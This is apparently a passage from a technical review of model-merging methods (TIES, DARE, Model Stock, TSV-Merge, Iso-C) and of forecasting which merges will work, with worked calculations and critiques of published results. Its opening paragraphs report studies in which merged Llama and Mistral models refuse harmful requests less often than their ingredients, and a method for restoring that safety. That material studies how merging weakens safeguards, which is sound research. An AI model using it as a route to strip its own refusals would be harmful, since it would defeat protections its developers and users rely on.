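The mean of the ingredients predicts the results for the Llama pairs to within about five points. Every Llama merge in the table was less safe than the chat model alone. The task-arithmetic merge of all three appears safer than the mean, but it solved only 13% of school mathematics problems, compared with 79% for the mathematics expert, so part of its apparent safety may be general damage to the model. With another method, Model Stock, the Llama chat and code merge scored 17.25%, below both ingredients. The Mistral merges complied more often than either ingredient.

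*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) argues that merging a chat model back towards its own base model must give a model at least as safe as the base model, which anyone can already download. The paper's measurements fit this argument. As the base model's share grew, scores on a test of toxic writing got worse and settled near the base model's level, while scores for hazardous knowledge hardly changed. The Mistral result weakens the argument as a general rule about weight averages, because a merged model's behaviour need not lie between the behaviours of the models that went into it.

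Merging can also restore safety. *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) starts with models that became less safe during ordinary fine-tuning. It merges in layers from a safety-trained model, but only where the angle between weight changes suggests that a layer has moved away from safe behaviour. Across four language models, this reduced harmful answers with little or no loss of ability on the task.

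The safety update's share of the merge seems to matter. In the experiment by Kozodoi and colleagues, only one of the five adapters was for safety. In the four-billion-parameter model, averaging never produced a refusal rate above 25.5% on harmful requests, while task arithmetic reached 50% and TIES 68.5%. They give no rate for the safety adapter alone, so their results show how the methods compare but not how much safety each merge lost. Greedy soup, which chose adapters by their effect on accuracy in other areas, produced a refusal rate of at most 23%. Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that it may have left out the safety adapter.

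A merged model can also keep refusing harmful requests but lose another skill. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, fine-tuned one copy of a small Gemma 3 chat model to refuse attempts to trick it into harmful answers, and another to rate medical requests on a four-level scale of harm. The first refused 88% of the attacks, and the second chose the right level 77% of the time. Four kinds of equal merge still refused 81 to 85% of the attacks but chose the right level at most 12.9% of the time. Random choice among four levels would score about 25%, so the merged models must often have failed to give a rating.

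The two task vectors were almost at right angles, with a cosine of 0.011, so opposed directions do not explain the loss. The refusal vector was four to five times longer than the rating vector in every layer, and the refusal model had trained on about 29 times as many examples. Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusal model on the same number of examples as the rating model. Three of the four merges still rated harm correctly at most 10.5% of the time. The fourth, which combines DARE with TIES, improved from 0.8% to 20%, but its refusal rate dropped from 85.3% to 29.2%. The difference in length probably contributed to the collapse, but the smaller dataset also made the refusal model weaker on its own. Rescaling the original vectors to equal length before merging would separate these two effects, but Choudhary and colleagues leave that for later work.

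## Do merging methods designed to remove interference work better?

Researchers have designed many merging methods to reduce interference between task vectors. Six well-known methods use only the weights, so they need neither training data nor any knowledge of what a component does (other methods use activations or the roles of components). Each of the six is based on a different theory of what interference is. On sets of clearly separate tasks, some beat task arithmetic, often by only a few points. In a large comparison on public language models, most did worse than a plain average, but much of that result depended on how far each method's settings moved the weights.

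### TIES

Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-MERGING*, trace interference to two causes. Most entries of a task vector are small and contribute little to its own task, but they dilute another task's large entries when an engineer averages the two. Task vectors can also change the same weight in opposite directions, so that the changes cancel. TIES deals with both causes in three steps:

1. Trim each task vector by keeping its largest entries, typically the top 20%, and setting the rest to zero.
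2. Elect a sign for each weight by adding up the remaining entries and taking the sign of the total.
3. For each weight, average only the nonzero entries that have the elected sign.

The engineer then multiplies the result by a coefficient λ and adds it to the base model. Here is the calculation for three made-up task vectors over four weights, where trimming keeps the two largest entries of each vector.

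| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| τ_A | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| τ_B | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| τ_C | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.7 |
| Plain average | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.13 | −0.33 |
| τ_A trimmed | 0.8 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| τ_B trimmed | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| τ_C trimmed | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.7 |
| Sum after trimming | 1.4 | 0 | 0.3 | −1.2 |
| Elected sign | + | none | + | − |
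| TIES | 0.7 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.6 |

For weight 1, the plain average is (0.8 + 0.6 − 0.1)/3 = 0.43. TIES ignores the small negative entry and gets (0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 0.7. Tasks A and C conflict on weight 3, which A lowers by 0.6 and C raises by 0.9. Under plain averaging, the two changes nearly cancel. TIES elects the positive sign and applies task C's change in full, which leaves the weight further from task A's value than plain averaging would. TIES doesn't remove the conflict, and this works well only if the model can do task A without that task's change to the weight.

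The TIES result is also more than twice as long as the plain average (1.29 against 0.57), because opposing changes no longer cancel and the sums are divided by smaller numbers. A fair comparison therefore requires tuning the coefficient separately for each method. Yadav and colleagues tuned them this way, using validation data for eight image tasks and seven language tasks.

| Model | Separate fine-tuned models | Plain average | Task arithmetic | TIES |
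| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 90.5% | 65.8% | 70.1% | 73.6% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 94.2% | 79.6% | 84.5% | 86.0% |
| T5-base | 82.8% | 65.9% | 73.2% | 73.9% |
| T5-large | 88.8% | 59.6% | 73.3% | 76.9% |

TIES scored 0.7 to 3.6 points higher than task arithmetic but still 8 to 17 points lower than the separate models. If conflicting signs and small entries caused most of that gap, removing them should have closed more of it.

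The coefficient λ mattered at least as much as the choice of method. Yadav and colleagues recommend keeping the top 20% of entries and setting λ = 1 when there is no validation data. With default settings for both methods, TIES scored 72.4% on ViT-B/32 and task arithmetic scored 60.4%. Tuning reduced this 12-point difference to 3.5 points. Yadav and colleagues also tested TIES with one part removed at a time, and on T5-base the score fell most, by 2.5 points, when they removed the scaling by λ.

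### DARE

DARE (Yu et al., 2023, *Language Models are Super Mario*) randomly sets each entry of a task vector to zero with probability p and divides the remaining entries by 1 − p. With p = 0.9, about one entry in ten remains, at ten times its original size. Yu and colleagues theorize that task vectors are highly redundant and interfere when they change the same weights. If two vectors each keep a random tenth of their entries, they overlap on only about 1% of the weights.

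The rescaling is there to preserve each layer's output on average. Suppose a task vector changes one output of a layer by

Δw_1x_1 + Δw_2x_2 + … + Δw_nx_n

where the x's are the layer's inputs. DARE multiplies each term by 1/(1 − p) with probability 1 − p and by 0 otherwise, so the expected value of each term stays the same. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) extends this argument to the loss, which should barely change because the random errors average out over so many weights.

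How well they average out depends on the variance, which works out to

p/(1 − p) · [(Δw_1x_1)² + … + (Δw_nx_n)²]

If the change in an output is the sum of 5,000 equal terms, the typical error is about 4% of that change at p = 0.9 and 14% at p = 0.99. The relative error is larger when the terms partly cancel and smaller when there are more terms. This fits Yu and colleagues' finding that larger models can lose more entries. A 70-billion-parameter mathematics model still worked well with 99% of its task vector deleted, while the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions failed.

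The errors also grow with the size of the weight changes. In most of the models that Yu and colleagues tested, fine-tuning had changed each weight by less than 0.002. They then took a code model built on Code Llama, a version of Llama 2 with much more training on code. When they computed its task vector from the original Llama 2, many entries were larger than 0.01. Deleting 10% of the entries reduced the model's score on a programming test from 63.4% to zero.

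DARE can preserve a single model's behavior without removing interference between merged models. It leaves the expected value of every task vector unchanged, and therefore the expected sum of several vectors. In the linear regime, each vector then has the same average effect on the other tasks' outputs as before, although random deletion can spread out the collisions between vectors.

For BERT-sized models, Yu and colleagues found that adding DARE to five merging methods changed their average scores by between −0.03 and +0.84 points. They also merged three 13-billion-parameter models, one each for following instructions, mathematics and code. Adding DARE to task arithmetic raised the merged model's programming score from 18.3% to 23.2% but lowered its school mathematics score from 58.5% to 56.5%.

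DARE helped TIES more, raising the mathematics score from 15.8% to 36.2% when Yu and colleagues merged the instruction and mathematics models. They suggest that TIES's trimming step normally removes useful small entries, but after DARE it removes mostly zeros. Task arithmetic without DARE scored 66.3% on the same merge, so DARE closed only part of the gap between TIES and the simpler method.

One of the DARE paper's headline gains is that merging the instruction and code models improved on the code model by 19.57% on a second programming test. This is a relative gain, from 27.6% to 33.0%, and the instruction model alone scored higher, at 34.0%. In January 2024, a merge made with DARE did rank first among 7-billion-parameter models on a public leaderboard, averaging 75.49 against 75.29 for one of the models merged.

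### Model Stock

In *Model Stock*, Jang, Yun and Han (2024) start from a different problem, the noise that training adds. They fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet fifty times, changing only the random seed. The models were all nearly the same distance from their common centre, 13.13 on average with a standard deviation of 0.004. A single model got 79.72% of ImageNet right, an average of two got 80.24%, and an average of all fifty got 80.59%. In their account, each fine-tuned model is the centre plus a random error, and averaging works because the errors cancel.

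Fine-tuning fifty models is expensive, so Jang and colleagues estimate the point nearest the centre from two. They use the angle θ between the two task vectors. A small angle means that the models agree and that their average is probably close to the centre. A large angle means that much of each task vector is error, so the method moves the average back towards the base model:

θ_new = θ_0 + t · (average of the task vectors), with t = 2 cos θ / (1 + cos θ)

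At 60 degrees, cos θ is 0.5 and t is 0.67. The method calculates t separately for each layer and needs no validation data. Jang and colleagues used two fine-tuned models and reached better accuracy than a comparable model soup of 48. Their larger ViT-L/14 model scored 87.8% on ImageNet and averaged 74.9% on five harder variants of the test.

These models were all trained on the same task. The formula treats a skill that only one model has as if it were random error. If two unrelated tasks have task vectors at right angles, cos θ is zero, so t is zero and the formula returns the unedited base model, which is free of interference but has neither new skill.

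### Methods based on singular values

TIES and DARE treat a task vector as a long list of separate numbers. A layer's weights form a matrix, however, and three newer methods use that structure. They rely on the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = σ_1u_1v_1ᵀ + σ_2u_2v_2ᵀ + …

Each piece takes the part of the layer's input along the direction v_k, scales it by the singular value σ_k, and adds the result to the output along the direction u_k. The pieces are in order of size, and within one matrix the v's are at right angles to each other, as are the u's. But directions from two tasks' matrices can overlap, and then an input meant for one task can trigger the other task's change.

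TSV-Merge treats this overlap as the interference. *Model Merging* (2026) explains that a small fraction of the pieces is enough to reproduce a layer's function closely, so the rest of each task's pieces can be dropped to make room for the other tasks. With T tasks, the method keeps the largest 1/T of each task's pieces and places the directions from all the tasks side by side. It then replaces them with the closest set of directions at right angles to each other. *Exploring the potential and limitations of Model Merging for Multi-Domain Adaptation* (2026), which describes the method for speech recognition, calls this step whitening. Finally, the method rebuilds one matrix from the new directions and the original singular values.

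For example, if one task writes along (1, 0) and another along (0.6, 0.8), the angle between them is about 53 degrees. TSV-Merge rotates each direction about 18 degrees away from the other, making them perpendicular. This removes the overlap, but each task now writes along a slightly different direction from the one training produced.

Keeping the largest pieces may not be the best choice either. *AdaRank* (2025) merged the full task vectors of all tasks but one, then added the remaining task's pieces to see how each affected the losses. The largest pieces helped their own task most but also interfered most with the others. For some pieces, the harm to other tasks may exceed the benefit to their own.

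Iso-C, introduced in *No Task Left Behind* (2025), also uses the decomposition to improve merging, but it targets differences in strength between directions. It adds the task vectors, then replaces all the singular values of the combined matrix with their mean, so 9, 2 and 1 would become 4, 4 and 4. The theory is that a few strong directions dominate the sum and hurt performance on tasks that depend on weaker ones. Equalising the values gives every direction the same strength, including any that contain only noise.

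Subspace Boosting makes a milder correction for the same problem, which its inventors call rank collapse. It leaves the largest singular values alone and raises the small ones to a cutoff. The cutoff is the first value, counting down from the largest, at which the running total reaches a chosen share β of the sum of all the values. With β = 0.8, the values 9, 2 and 1 become 9, 2 and 2. An engineer can apply it after task arithmetic, TIES or another merging method.

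*Model Merging* calls TSV-Merge the new state of the art. However, the evidence for methods designed to remove interference came mainly from image models such as CLIP and small language models such as T5, usually with one fine-tuned model per clearly defined task.

### A test on public language models

Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of Model Merging Techniques in Large Language Models*, tested whether such gains carry over to larger language models. They used two Llama 3 and two Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. For each, they downloaded twelve fine-tuned versions that other people had published. These versions varied widely and included an Italian model, a theorem prover and a model for evaluating business offers on the television show *Shark Tank*. The researchers merged between two and twelve versions of the same model at a time, then averaged accuracy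 over sixteen standard tests of knowledge, common sense and reasoning.

Hitit, Girrbach and Akata published a revision, *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, in March 2026. The table gives the change from the base model, in percentage points, after merging all twelve versions, averaged over the four base models.

| Method | November 2025 | March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
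| Task arithmetic | +1.02 | +1.02 |
| Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | +1.07 | +1.07 |
| Model Stock | +0.13 | +0.13 |
| TIES | −4.32 | +0.13 |
| TIES with Subspace Boosting | −8.67 | +0.36 |
| TSV-Merge | −2.36 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −5.36 | −5.36 |

The simplest method did about as well as any. Its gain was small but surprising, because only a quarter of the fine-tuned versions beat their base model, and on average they scored 1.11 points below it. Subspace Boosting added almost nothing to this gain with twelve models, and with two models it increased the loss from 0.02 points to 4.52.

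Hitit and colleagues also say that task arithmetic usually beat the best single fine-tuned version. Their table for this comparison can't be right, because it lists 17% to 75% of the individual versions as better than the supposed best one. Their comparison with the base model is more reliable.

The two TIES results come from different coefficients. The first paper does not state its coefficient. The revision uses 0.1, after a search in which accuracy fell steadily as the coefficient rose from 0.1 to 1.9. This small coefficient removed the damage, but it also keeps the merged model close to the base model, so a change of +0.13 is weak evidence that TIES combined anything useful. In the first paper, Hitit and colleagues concluded that merging methods mostly fail on large language models. The revision limits this conclusion to merges of mixed models whose training may overlap or conflict.

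### What "coefficient 1" meant

Hitit and colleagues report a coefficient of 1 for task arithmetic, but their edit was the plain average of the twelve models. In the original method, that is a coefficient of 1/12, and a coefficient of 1 would add all twelve task vectors at full strength. The difference arose because they used mergekit, a popular merging program, with a setting that divides the sum by the total of the individual weights, as the revision explains in an appendix. When they turned the setting off, accuracy fell quickly as the coefficient increased, even within the usual range. Averaging therefore did well in their test, while task arithmetic in the original sense, with large coefficients, did badly.

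The other methods did not get the same treatment. Suppose twelve task vectors have the same length L and are at right angles to one another. Their average has length L/√12, or about 0.29L, while their sum has length √12 · L, or about 3.5L. TSV-Merge with a coefficient of 1 gives a vector of length up to about 3.5L, depending on how much the truncation removes, so it can move the model up to twelve times as far as averaging does with the same coefficient.

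Iso-C has the same problem. Replacing singular values with their mean can't make a matrix longer, and in the example above it reduces the length from √(9² + 2² + 1²) = 9.3 to √(4² + 4² + 4²) = 6.9. If Iso-C had started from the average that the researchers called task arithmetic, it would have stayed closer to the base model than averaging did. They found that it moved much further away, so it must have started from a longer vector, probably the undivided sum. The extra distance comes from that scaling, not from equalising the singular values.

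Hitit and colleagues kept the coefficient at 1 for TSV-Merge and Iso-C and report no search over other values. A lower coefficient rescued TIES and might have rescued these two as well. The published losses show that both methods are risky on mixed models with a coefficient of 1, but they don't show that handling interference this way is worse than ignoring it. Even for TIES, coefficients may not be comparable across papers, because the formula that Hitit and colleagues print divides by the number of models merged, while Yadav and colleagues divide only by the number that agree in sign.

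Model Stock gives an unusually clean check on the importance of scale, because it is just averaging with the coefficient t. For n models the formula becomes

t = n cos θ / (1 + (n − 1) cos θ)

Hitit and colleagues list the cosine between every pair of task vectors, so one can estimate t and compare it with Model Stock's gain as a share of averaging's gain.

| Base model | Mean cosine | Estimated t | Gain from averaging | Gain from Model Stock | Model Stock's share |
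| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.008 | 8% | +0.89 | +0.09 | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.023 | 22% | +1.56 | +0.36 | 23% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.001 | 1% | +0.88 | +0.01 | 1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.005 | 6% | +0.74 | +0.05 | 7% |

The match is close, even though the estimate uses one angle per pair of models and the method calculates t layer by layer. The fraction of the gain that Model Stock obtained was about the same as the fraction of the distance it moved. It moved too little here because its formula treats differences between the models as noise, and anyone could have predicted this from the angles before running any tests.

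### Does distance from the base model explain the damage?

Hitit and colleagues attribute their results to how far each method moves the weights. Averaging and Model Stock generally stayed within 50 units of the base model. TSV-Merge and Iso-C often moved 100 to 300 units in the two smaller models and more than 300 in the two larger ones. TIES also moved far and performed badly in the first paper, but in the revision it stayed close to the base model and no longer performed badly. The researchers suggest that methods that move the weights far leave the low-loss region around the base model, so the merged model loses general abilities. They describe the correlation between distance and damage as strong but don't quantify it.

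They also offer an explanation for why averaging stays close. The task vectors were nearly at right angles, and some layers changed in opposite directions, so much of the movement shrinks or cancels in the average. TIES keeps the largest entries and discards those that disagree in sign, so the remaining changes add up. They suspect that in mixed models these large entries don't represent a shared skill. If they are right, the cancellation that TIES was designed to prevent protects an average of unrelated models.

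A short calculation shows why small steps could help. Suppose that a task vector at full strength brings a benefit a in proportion to its size, and damage b that grows with the square of its size, as curvature effects do. Averaging n unrelated models applies each vector at strength 1/n, so the total change is about

n · (a/n) − n · (b/n²) = a − b/n

Averaging preserves the benefits and shrinks the damage. The measured changes for one model (−1.11) and twelve (+1.02) give a = 1.21 and b = 2.32. The formula then predicts +0.05 for two models, +0.63 for four and +0.92 for eight. Hitit and colleagues measured −0.02, +0.50 and +0.87. The formula is fitted to averages over four base models and ignores cross-terms, but it reproduces the pattern without using any information about which skills the models had learned.

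Distance can't be the whole explanation, though. Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting also generally stayed within 50 units of the base model, but its two-model merges lost 4.52 points on average and 7.95 points for the larger Qwen model. TSV-Merge moved much further from the base model but lost only 1.41 points with two models. Raising the weak singular values apparently does harm that distance doesn't measure.

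DARE provides the opposite counterexample. Deleting 90% of a task vector's entries and multiplying the rest by ten makes the vector about √10, or 3.2, times as long, yet Yu and colleagues found that models usually kept their abilities. The added length consists mostly of random changes whose effects average out, while the same increase in the original direction could ruin the model. Distance is a useful warning within a given direction, because moving further eventually does damage, but it is much less reliable for comparing methods that move in different directions.

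### General ability and the experts' own skills

The sixteen tests in Hitit and colleagues' comparison measure general ability, not whether a merged model can still write Italian, prove theorems or judge a business offer. Averaging applies each of the twelve task vectors at a twelfth of its strength, so a merged model could gain a point in general knowledge and lose most of the special skills that TIES and TSV-Merge were meant to preserve. The comparison tests whether an engineer can improve a base model by merging whatever is available, which is useful to know but isn't what the CLIP and T5 experiments tested.

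When researchers did test the experts' own skills, the ranking was sometimes reversed. In Kozodoi and colleagues' experiment with five adapters, TIES kept far more mathematical ability than averaging did when the adapters had trained for a long time. But Cohere's engineers, who had coordinated the training of the experts they merged for Command A, found no significant benefit from more complicated methods.

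Hitit and colleagues ran one smaller test with specialist models. For each Qwen model, they merged three mathematics specialists, three medical specialists, and all six, then tested the merged models on multiple-choice questions and reasoning problems from the two areas. For the larger Qwen model, the merge of all six performed nearly as well in each area as the merge of that area's three specialists, whichever merging method they used. For the smaller model, the differences between these merges were larger with Iso-C and with task arithmetic plus Subspace Boosting.

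They take this to confirm that the losses in the main test came from mixing models without clearly separate roles. The result shows that adding a second, distinct specialty doesn't always hurt. But these merges contained at most six models instead of twelve, and that alone reduces how far a sum that isn't averaged moves the weights. A direct test would merge twelve specialists and twelve mixed models at matched distances from the base model, then measure their general ability and the skills they were trained for.

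## Can the outcome of a merge be predicted before it is made?

An engineer with twenty fine-tuned models can merge them in 190 pairs, and no merging method is best for all of them. Building the merges is quick, but testing them takes much longer. A forecast based only on measurements of the separate models would save most of that work. Researchers looked for such measurements in several papers from 2026, and in the most direct test, forecasts explained between a fifth and a half of the differences between merges.

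### A mergeability score for each update

Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Will it Merge?*, start from the idea that some updates survive merging better than others. To score an update, they merge it with M others drawn at random and test the merged model on the update's own task. They repeat this N times with new partners. The mergeability score is the average result:

S = (result of merge 1 + … + result of merge N) / N

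For most merges they used KnOTS, a method that rewrites all the adapters in a shared set of directions before combining them.

In their first experiment, each adapter corrected a single fact. The researchers gave Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, 1,931 questions with eight possible answers each. For each of the 824 questions it got wrong, they trained an adapter on the Wikipedia page about the question's subject. This corrected the answer in 639 cases. They then merged each of those 639 adapters with 50 others, five or ten times. An adapter whose fact survived four of five merges scored 0.8. The scores did not match what chance would produce if all the adapters were equally robust.

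Adapters survived merging more often when the base model's probability for the correct answer was close to its probability for its top answer. To see why this gap might matter, suppose training shifts the balance between the two answers by 60 points toward the correct one, and a tenth of that shift survives the merge. The remaining 6 points would put the correct answer ahead if it had been 5 points behind, but not if it had been 40 points behind.

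The second experiment used 81 public adapters for a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model, each at least 99% accurate on its own task before merging. Again, scores were higher for tasks that the base model already did well, but this is weaker evidence because the score here is the merged model's accuracy. If the base model gets 90% on one task and 20% on another, a merge that wipes out both updates still gives scores of 0.9 and 0.2, which match the base model's accuracy perfectly. Measuring how much of each gain from fine-tuning remained would avoid this problem.

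The single-fact experiment is less exposed to it, since the base model got all of those questions wrong. Even so, the 50 partners alone might correct an answer that the base model nearly got right. Merges that leave out the adapter being scored would test this, but Rahamim and colleagues don't report any.

For the single-fact adapters, the mergeability score was only weakly correlated with the size of the update (0.10) and its largest singular value (0.09). However, the researchers had trained all these adapters with the same settings, and the average size differed little between groups with different scores (14.7 to 15.3), so a correlation would have been hard to detect. Sizes varied more in the public collection, where the lowest-scoring group had an average size of 1.15, compared with 0.57 to 0.73 for the others. That fits the damage Horoi and colleagues found when they merged models after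 long training.

Rahamim and colleagues conclude that mergeability depends mainly on the update and not on its partners. They merged adapters that had a perfect score with partners from low-, middle- and high-scoring groups, and the choice of partners made almost no difference. But these adapters were chosen because they had already survived every merge. Adapters that survive only some merges would better test whether partners matter. In merges of only about five adapters, high-scoring ones no longer did reliably better than low-scoring ones.

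The score is also not a forecast, because measuring it requires trial merges. The researchers ran five for each of 639 adapters, or 3,195 in total. An engineer could measure the base model's knowledge in advance, but the paper shows its effect through group averages and does not use it to forecast new merges. When the researchers replaced KnOTS with plain averaging, the link between the score and the base model's knowledge disappeared, perhaps because few adapters then had intermediate scores.

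They tried one practical use, giving more weight to adapters for tasks that the base model does badly. In a merge of four adapters, this preserved more of the two weak skills with little loss in the two strong ones. This example illustrates the idea but is too small to show how often it would work.

### Forecasting pairs from 28 measures

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mergeability*, tested forecasts on merges that had played no part in fitting them. They fine-tuned two versions of CLIP on 20 image tasks and merged all 190 pairs with five methods. They also computed 28 measures of how the two models in each pair relate, none of which requires the merge. Some compare the length and angle of the task vectors, or the singular values and directions of the weight changes. Others compare the two models' activations or gradients on ten examples per task. The forecast is a weighted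 sum of the measures:

score = w_1m_1 + w_2m_2 + … + w_28m_28

The researchers chose the weights w to make the score correlate as strongly as possible with the merged model's average normalised accuracy on the two tasks. A penalty pushed the weights of unhelpful measures towards zero.

They then left out one task at a time, fitted the weights on the 171 pairs without it, and forecast the outcomes of the 19 pairs that included it. The table gives the average correlation over the 20 left-out tasks. Squaring this average gives roughly the share of the variation between merges that the forecast explains.

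| Merging method | ViT-B/16, correlation | ViT-B/16, variation explained | ViT-B/32, correlation | ViT-B/32, variation explained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task arithmetic | 0.445 | 20% | 0.619 | 38% |
| Averaging | 0.589 | 35% | 0.699 | 49% |
| TSV-Merge | 0.627 | 39% | 0.692 | 48% |
| TIES | 0.463 | 21% | 0.543 | 29% |
| DARE | 0.596 | 36% | 0.684 | 47% |

If forecasts and outcomes both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.445 between them means that the forecasts rank two randomly chosen merges correctly about 65% of the time. With a correlation of 0.699, this rises to about 75%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The forecasts are less useful for predicting the size of an outcome. Even after the best possible rescaling, their typical error would be only 10 to 29% smaller than the error from always guessing the average.

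Zhou and colleagues aimed to rank merges, not to predict exact accuracies. When they instead fitted the weights to minimise squared error, the correlation on left-out tasks fell to about 0.15. They attribute the drop to the fit having to learn the scale of the outcomes as well as their order. However, an ordinary least-squares fit with a constant term reaches the highest correlation on its training data that any weighted sum can. Their formula has no constant term, so the drop may come from the set-up rather than from any special difficulty in predicting exact accuracies.

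The gradients of the fine-tuned models' losses contributed most to the forecasts. Removing the six gradient measures lowered the correlation by 0.15 for ViT-B/16 and 0.13 for ViT-B/32, more than removing any other group of measures did. The distance between the two models' gradients had a negative weight for every method and both versions of CLIP, so pairs with more distant gradients tended to merge worse.

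No measure was reliable by itself. For ViT-B/16, the correlation between gradient distance and the outcome ranged from −0.06 to −0.26, depending on the merging method. The correlation for the product of the two models' average activations reached 0.57 with TSV-Merge but was −0.08 with TIES. For the cosine between the task vectors, the correlation never exceeded 0.08, which is further evidence that how close task vectors are to right angles is a weak predictor of whether a merge will work.

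The researchers call their approach interpretable because anyone can see which measures drive a forecast, but those measures don't show which component recognises a car or a digit.

They also tried to make models easier to merge by penalising large gradients during fine-tuning. Normalised accuracy after merging rose by 0.41 on average, with gains for four of the five methods.

### Does mergeability belong to one model or to the pair?

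Zhou and colleagues argue that mergeability is not a fixed property of a model, mainly because the weights given to each measure when forecasting a merge differ between merging methods. On average, two methods shared 64% of their five most important measures and agreed on the sign of the weight for 79% of all 28 measures. For TSV-Merge and TIES, the signs agreed for only 57%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a pair of models that merges well under one method may fail under another.

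This is evidence that the method matters, but it is weaker evidence about the partner. Because many of the measures overlap, different weights can produce similar forecasts, and the sign of a weight close to zero means little. Rahamim and colleagues found that adapters that scored high under KnOTS also tended to score high under TIES and averaging.

The most important measure may even describe the two models separately. If their gradients g_A and g_B are nearly at right angles, then

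‖g_A − g_B‖² ≈ ‖g_A‖² + ‖g_B‖²

which is a sum of one number for each model. The cosine between the gradients does depend on the pair, but it received less than a tenth of the weight. A direct test would give each of the 20 models a single score and check how well the sums of two scores match the 190 results.

Much of the disagreement may come from the number of partners. If partners differ in how much they harm an update, and these effects are independent, the average effect of 50 random partners varies only about a seventh as much as the effect of one. The choice of partners could therefore matter a great deal when two adapters are merged but hardly at all when 51 are.

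The two groups also measured different outcomes. Rahamim and colleagues tested only the scored update's own task, while Zhou and colleagues averaged over both tasks in the pair. That average would depend on the partner even if each model always kept the same share of its own skill. Single-fact adapters that change one matrix of a language model are also very different from image models fine-tuned on whole tasks. Running both analyses on the same models would show how much the results still disagree.

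### Model size and number of ingredients

Some patterns hold on average across many merges. According to Rahamim and colleagues, two earlier comparisons, *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (Yadav, Vu and colleagues, 2024) and *MergeBench* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), found that larger and stronger base models are easier to merge.

*SimMerge* (Bolton, Aakanksha and colleagues, 2026) also found that larger models lost less when merged. It combined three of Cohere's specialised models at a time. Across four areas, plain averaging lost a mean of 23% of the expert's score with 7-billion-parameter models and 14.5% with 111-billion-parameter models. With the larger models, the mean loss was 12% instead of 24% for SLERP and 14% instead of 27% for TIES. The experts at the two sizes were different models, so size may not be the only cause.

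Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Nearby Experts Composable?*, found a similar trend with experts made without training. They made 5,000 random changes to a chat model's weights, then averaged the change that most improved one task with the change that most improved another. With the smallest Qwen2.5 model, at half a billion parameters, the merged model beat the original on both tasks in 11% of cases. The share rose to 18%, 27% and 33% for models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

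Adding more models usually makes a merge worse at each expert's task. In the merges that Bolton and colleagues selected with their forecasting method, the average loss was 14.5% with two models, 16.0% with three and 17.9% with four. Single-fact adapters also lost their fact completely more often when merged with 50 others than with 10.

An engineer can use such trends to guess the average loss for a new size or number of models. The formula a − b/n similarly approximated the average gains that Hitit and colleagues measured. Neither helps to pick the three most promising of fifty merges with the same size and number of models.

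### Choosing the method and the order

SimMerge is a small neural network that predicts which merging method will work best for a particular pair of models. It compares the two models' weights, as well as their activations, attention and next-word probabilities on unlabelled prompts. From these similarities, it predicts how the merged model would score on a given task if the pair were merged by averaging, SLERP or TIES.

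Bolton and colleagues trained SimMerge on 240 pairs already merged and tested with all three methods. Averaging was best for 96 pairs, SLERP for 88 and TIES for 56, so always choosing averaging would be right 40% of the time. In a test on 60 new pairs, SimMerge identified the best method 87.5% of the time when it was averaging, 82.8% when it was SLERP and 68.2% when it was TIES. These percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of merges out of 60, so they may be averages over several runs.

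The researchers compared the results using the share of the gap closed:

(merged model − other model) / (expert − other model)

All three scores are for the expert's own task. SimMerge closed an average of 65.0% of the gap across code, mathematics, multilingual questions and retrieval, compared with 41.8% for averaging, the best fixed method.

Part of this advantage requires no information about the particular models. Averaging closed 69.0% of the gap for code and 37.1% for multilingual questions, TIES closed 83.3% for mathematics, and SLERP closed 23.0% for retrieval, for a mean of 53.1%. An engineer who looked up the best method for each area would therefore get about half of SimMerge's advantage over plain averaging. The other half suggests that the similarity measures carry useful information about individual pairs of models.

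The comparison covers only the expert's task, on which the unmerged expert closes 100% of the gap by definition. The method that scores best on that task may also do the most damage to the other model's skill. Predicting whether a merged model can do both tasks would require a forecast for each.

With three or four models, SimMerge also chooses the order. It joins them one at a time with equal weight at each step, and its chosen order closed 11 to 47 percentage points more of the gap than a random order with the same methods. But the order also changes how much each model contributes. Under plain averaging, joining a and b and then adding c gives

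½(½a + ½b) + ½c = ¼a + ¼b + ½c

The last model counts twice as much as either of the others. Always putting the expert last might achieve much of the same gain, so it would be a useful comparison.

SimMerge transferred to larger models without retraining. In three-way merges of 111-billion-parameter models, the merges it chose scored 7.8% below the expert, compared with 12.4% below for SLERP, the best fixed method.

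### Falling back when a merge looks doubtful

A selection procedure can also reject every merge and keep the original model. Ji and colleagues test up to 50 merges for each pair of tasks, using 200 validation examples per task, and accept a merge only if it improves performance on both tasks. In 525 trials with models of at least 1.5 billion parameters, they accepted a merge 457 times. On new test data, 279 of these merges improved performance on both tasks, but 90 reduced it on at least one.

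About one accepted merge in five therefore did harm after passing its test. Chance probably explains much of this. An accuracy measured on 200 examples is typically off by about three points, while the average gain on the less improved task was 0.61 points. Choosing the best of up to 50 merges also favours those that scored well on the validation examples by chance.

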